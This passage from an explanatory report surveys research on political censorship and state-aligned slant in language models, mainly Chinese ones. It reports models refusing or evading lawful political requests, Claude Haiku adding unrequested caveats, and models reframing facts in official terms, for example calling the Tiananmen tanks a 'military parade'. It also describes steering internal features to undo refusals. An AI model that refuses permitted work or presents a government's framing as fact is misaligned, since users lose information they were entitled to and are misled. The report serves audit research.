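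The audit's measures could also miss a partial restriction. Suppose the Amazon version refused 30 of the 100 questions and answered the other 70 just as its peers did. Its median deviation would be zero, since more than half of its answers matched theirs. The average-based measure would register the 30 refusals, but the 70 ordinary answers would dilute their effect. An auditor checking for any remaining restriction should therefore look at individual questions as well as the overall score.

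Testing a model in only one language can also miss restrictions that appear in another. Frank reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or gave slanted answers to the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, answered all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but refused some of them in Chinese.

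### A feature that changes the answer

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched for political slant inside two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find patterns in these numbers, called features, that correspond to particular ideas or behaviours. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the two models' numbers on the same text, looking for features that only one model had.

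Researchers called one of Qwen's features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. To test what it did, they strengthened or weakened it while the model was writing. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something close to propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They repeated the test on 30 prompts, using an AI judge to rate how closely the answers followed the party's narratives. The ratings rose and fell with the feature in Qwen but hardly changed when they tried the equivalent adjustment in Llama.

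They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the claim that Chinese loans trap poor countries in debt. These appeared in only some training runs of their tool, while the broad feature appeared in all of them. In a second test, they found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built this model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature from it, so the result is weaker confirmation than one from a model with separate origins would be.

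Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is a uniquely great nation. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Weakening it had no interpretable effect, whereas weakening Qwen's political feature changed the answer considerably. This suggests that Qwen's ordinary answers on sensitive topics depend on its political feature, while Llama's don't normally depend on the equivalent feature, even though Llama can produce nationalist text.

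These experiments are good evidence that the features affect what the models write, but they do not show where the features came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether they came from deliberate training or from the text the models were trained on. Both researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, but the models are public and they released their code, so others can check the results.

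Frank tried a related method with more mixed results. He compared a model's internal numbers for sensitive and ordinary questions, then removed the difference while the model answered. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but also got facts wrong, and sometimes wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square. Frank says the change removed the censorship in three other models and produced accurate answers, but accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell only from six to four. One of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which had little Chinese censorship to remove.

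### From refusal to reframing

A model can also follow a government's line without refusing to answer, by answering fluently in the government's preferred terms. Frank put politically sensitive questions to four models in Chinese and found four different strategies. Human reviewers classified 32 answers from each model and could place an answer in more than one category.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
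|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

An audit that counted only refusals would rank GLM-4 as the most restrictive of the four models, although it gave by far the most accurate answers. The audit would find no problem with Qwen.

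The same problem affected the experiment by Liu and colleagues. When they repeated it in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The refusal gap between China and the foreign democracy shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models evaded requests instead of refusing them. Refusals were still 29 points higher when a request involved organising others.

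Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied nine models that can read images. They showed the models photographs from public archives, asked about some of the same subjects in text, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. One answer described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. An AI judge marked an answer as "state-aligned" if it advanced the government's narrative over the documented facts, and marked refusals separately.

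Frank and, separately, Yang and colleagues tested successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Frank asked 16 questions in Chinese and had an AI judge score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Yang and colleagues collected 2,412 answers from each generation.

| Test | Model | Refused | Official framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 4.33 out of 5 |
| Text | Qwen3-8B | 25% | 4.83 out of 5 |
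| Text | Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 5.00 out of 5 |
| Images and text | Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% of answers |
| Images and text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% of answers |
| Images and text | Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% of answers |
| Images and text | Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% of answers |

Refusals rose from one question in 16 to four before falling to none, though Frank describes them as dropping to zero over three generations. The final zero is uncertain because the judge flagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as looking partly like refusals. The rise in official framing is much clearer in the larger study, where it increased with every generation.

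Some of that rise may be a side effect of better models. Yang and colleagues found that official framing depended on whether a model recognised the subject of a picture. A newer model can give the official account of a scene that an older one saw only as a man and some tanks, even if Alibaba has not changed its policy. Newer Qwen models also wrote about four times as much, so they had more chances to include a slanted phrase. Comparing answers about subjects that every generation recognised would help separate a change of policy from a gain in ability.

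The judges were also imperfect. In a sample of 200 answers, the main AI judge caught only 44% of those that most human experts considered state-aligned, though the experts had also marked 86% of the answers it marked. The experts often disagreed among themselves. Because the judge missed so many answers, the percentages in the table are probably too low, but this is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase.

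Chinese regulation gives developers a reason to replace refusals with approved answers, because its tests limit both forbidden content and refusals of political questions. A developer could do this in preference data by rating the official account above both critical answers and refusals. The Qwen results fit this strategy, but nobody has published the labels that Alibaba's annotators gave.

Reframing is harder for users to deal with than refusal. Users who get a refusal know that information is missing and can look elsewhere, but they may have no reason to check a confident description of a military parade. The evidence for a shift from refusal to reframing comes from one company's smaller models, so it doesn't establish that Chinese developers in general are making the same change.

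### Differences among developers

Chinese models differ too much for their country of origin alone to explain their behaviour. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts repeating claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. A model might refuse because it detects propaganda or because it avoids politics in general. To distinguish these, the researchers also requested posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded criticisms of China, such as one about the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. They made each request in four ways.

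| Model | Developer | Uncontroversial | Critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70% | 83% |

The percentages show how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash's percentage fell 78 points when the claim criticised China, while GLM 5.2's fell only 7. Even one developer's models can behave differently. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, made both GLM-4, which gave Frank mostly accurate answers in Chinese, and GLM-Z1, which was much more slanted.

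Part of Kimi's result comes from a filter that Quelle and colleagues detected, which Moonshot used to block 55 of the 200 requests with China-critical claims before the model could answer. Kimi kept the claim in about 48 of the 200, or 24%. Leaving out the blocked requests raises that rate to 33%, but the drop would still be about 55 points, so this filter does not account for most of it.

Frank's screen of 46 models produced a different ranking. He paired questions about China with similar questions about Western countries, for example matching Tiananmen with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University. Among the 38 models with usable results, Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the questions about China more often, by 74 points. The gap was almost zero for one version of DeepSeek V3 and 9 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2. These models were older than the ones in *InfoOps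 Bench*, and they were answering questions rather than writing posts that assert a claim. A model might discuss Taiwan's status but decline to write a post declaring it independent.

Small samples can also mislead. Kimi K2's gap was 88 points when Frank tried only eight pairs of questions, but 9 points when he used 32. With eight questions, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points. Frank's finding that refusals in Qwen fell to zero also calls for caution, because it is based on 16 questions.

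If companies under the same law produce such different models, the law leaves them considerable freedom, or they don't all apply it to the same products. A developer may restrict the chatbot it offers in China more heavily than a model it releases for download or sells abroad. None of these tests compared a company's Chinese and foreign services directly.

Some Western models were cautious as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the claim in only 70% of its posts about uncontroversial facts. Quelle and colleagues say it added unrequested advice about journalism, which the AI judge counted as weakening the claim. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models scored 14 to 18 points lower on claims critical of China than on uncontroversial ones. Claims about mass detention are more contentious than claims about the Olympics, so some of the drop might reflect ordinary caution. Claude Opus 5, however, was more willing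 to repeat claims critical of China than uncontroversial ones. In Frank's screen, Amazon's Nova was the only Western model that strongly censored questions about China, with a gap of 38 points. Frank suggests that its training data may be responsible.

### State media in the training text

Governments can influence models without controlling their developers, because models learn from text that governments publish or control. The strongest evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight and co-authors, which *Nature* published in May 2026. It combines six studies and covers 37 countries. Its main finding, as Quelle and colleagues summarise it, is that models rate governments more favourably when people ask in the national language of a country with tighter media control.

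According to Liu and colleagues, the *Nature* study also shows that state-controlled media appear in training data and can make a model more favourable to the leaders and institutions they promote. If a foreign government has enough text in the places where developers collect it, a company in California could therefore pass on that government's views without following its laws or even knowing that it had done so.

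The *Nature* study's audits date from 2023 and 2024, so its measurements may not describe current products. The 2026 image study provides some newer evidence in the same direction. Two models from outside China, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2, gave state-aligned answers 1.6% of the time in English and 6.4% in Chinese. For the Chinese models, the rate rose from 7.1% to 18.7%. Switching from English to Chinese multiplied the odds of a state-aligned answer by a similar factor in both groups, which is consistent with a shared cause, such as Chinese text in the training data.

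Yang and colleagues did not trace these answers to particular documents, and other differences between the languages could contribute. For instance, models gave much shorter answers in Chinese and may have left out facts that they included in English. Feedback could also leave the slant in place, because a developer that collects most of its preference data in one language, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may have little chance to correct a bias that appears mainly in another.

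Ko found the opposite pattern for questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese but only one in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. The data are too thin to support Ko's conclusion that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. Some of the gaps are only one or two answers, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, wrote the test and did most of the scoring himself. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so one that only described the dispute could fail. Ko also says that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but four of them had identical scores in both languages.

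Governments may try to place text where models will learn from it. Quelle and colleagues describe Pravda, a network of about 150 websites run from Moscow that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some observers suspect that its purpose is to get pro-Kremlin material into chatbots' training data and answers. Developers remove duplicated and low-quality text before training, so the number of articles is not a measure of the network's effect on models.

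### Looking for American influence

The methods that revealed differences in Chinese models provide much weaker evidence about the US government. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked about sensitive American topics, no system stood out. But their method finds outliers, and most of the systems compared were Western. If every American developer changed its models' answers about diversity programmes in the same way after the 2025 order on "woke AI", none would look unusual.

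The place-swapping experiment found no American equivalent of the Chinese models' domestic sensitivity. American models helped with every request about the foreign democracy, which the researchers represented with American cities. But the requests involved lawful political activity, which the US order does not ask developers to restrict. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism is not evidence of government influence either, because a model could easily learn national pride from ordinary American writing.

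A better test would compare models from before and after the order, both from companies that sell to federal agencies and from companies that don't. Researchers could ask all the models the same questions about diversity programmes, racism and disputed elections. Suppose answers from the federal suppliers' models moved 15 points towards the administration's position, while answers from the other companies' models moved 10. Only the extra 5 points would be evidence that the purchasing rules mattered, since public opinion or customers' tastes could have moved both groups' answers by 10. The comparison would still miss changes that a company made only to the version it supplied to the government.

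### Where preference data fits

Refusals are easier to connect to post-training than slanted answers. A pretrained model has not learned to decline requests consistently, so if a finished model refuses to organise a petition in Beijing but helps with the same petition abroad, post-training or a filter probably caused the difference. Researchers can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model learned it from example answers, human preferences or AI feedback.

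Arbabi and Kerschbaum showed that a model can pick up a slant just by imitating another model's answers. They trained a small Llama model on answers to questions about China, with DeepSeek's own service supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers and Claude supplying the rest. The more of DeepSeek's answers the model learned from, the further its own answers diverged from those of other models, and the divergence began after a single pass through the data. The training didn't require anyone to rank answers. A developer anywhere that trains a model on a Chinese model's output could therefore reproduce some of its restrictions without hiring annotators who share the Chinese government's views.

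Frank attributes the political behaviour he studied to post-training, but he did not compare the Chinese models with their pretrained versions. His nearest comparison is between GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, two models from one company that he describes as having the same architecture and different post-training. On his scale from 1 to 5, GLM-4 averaged 1.08 for propaganda in Chinese and GLM-Z1, which had extra training in reasoning, averaged 3.75. This large difference suggests that post-training can add a slant or bring one out. But the scores come from 16 questions and one AI judge, and they don't show whether the extra training used any preference data on politics.

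Researchers could look for the effect of preference data more directly by applying the place-swapping method to a Chinese developer's reward model and the pretrained model it was built from. They could write a helpful answer and a refusal to the same petition request, once for Beijing and once for Washington, and record the gap in reward between the two answers for each city. If the reward model scored the refusal higher only for Beijing, and the pretrained model showed no such difference in the probabilities it gave the two answers, the preference data would be the likely cause. The researchers would still need the developer's annotation records to learn whether annotators disliked the petition, followed a rule against it or had their votes removed by a reviewer.
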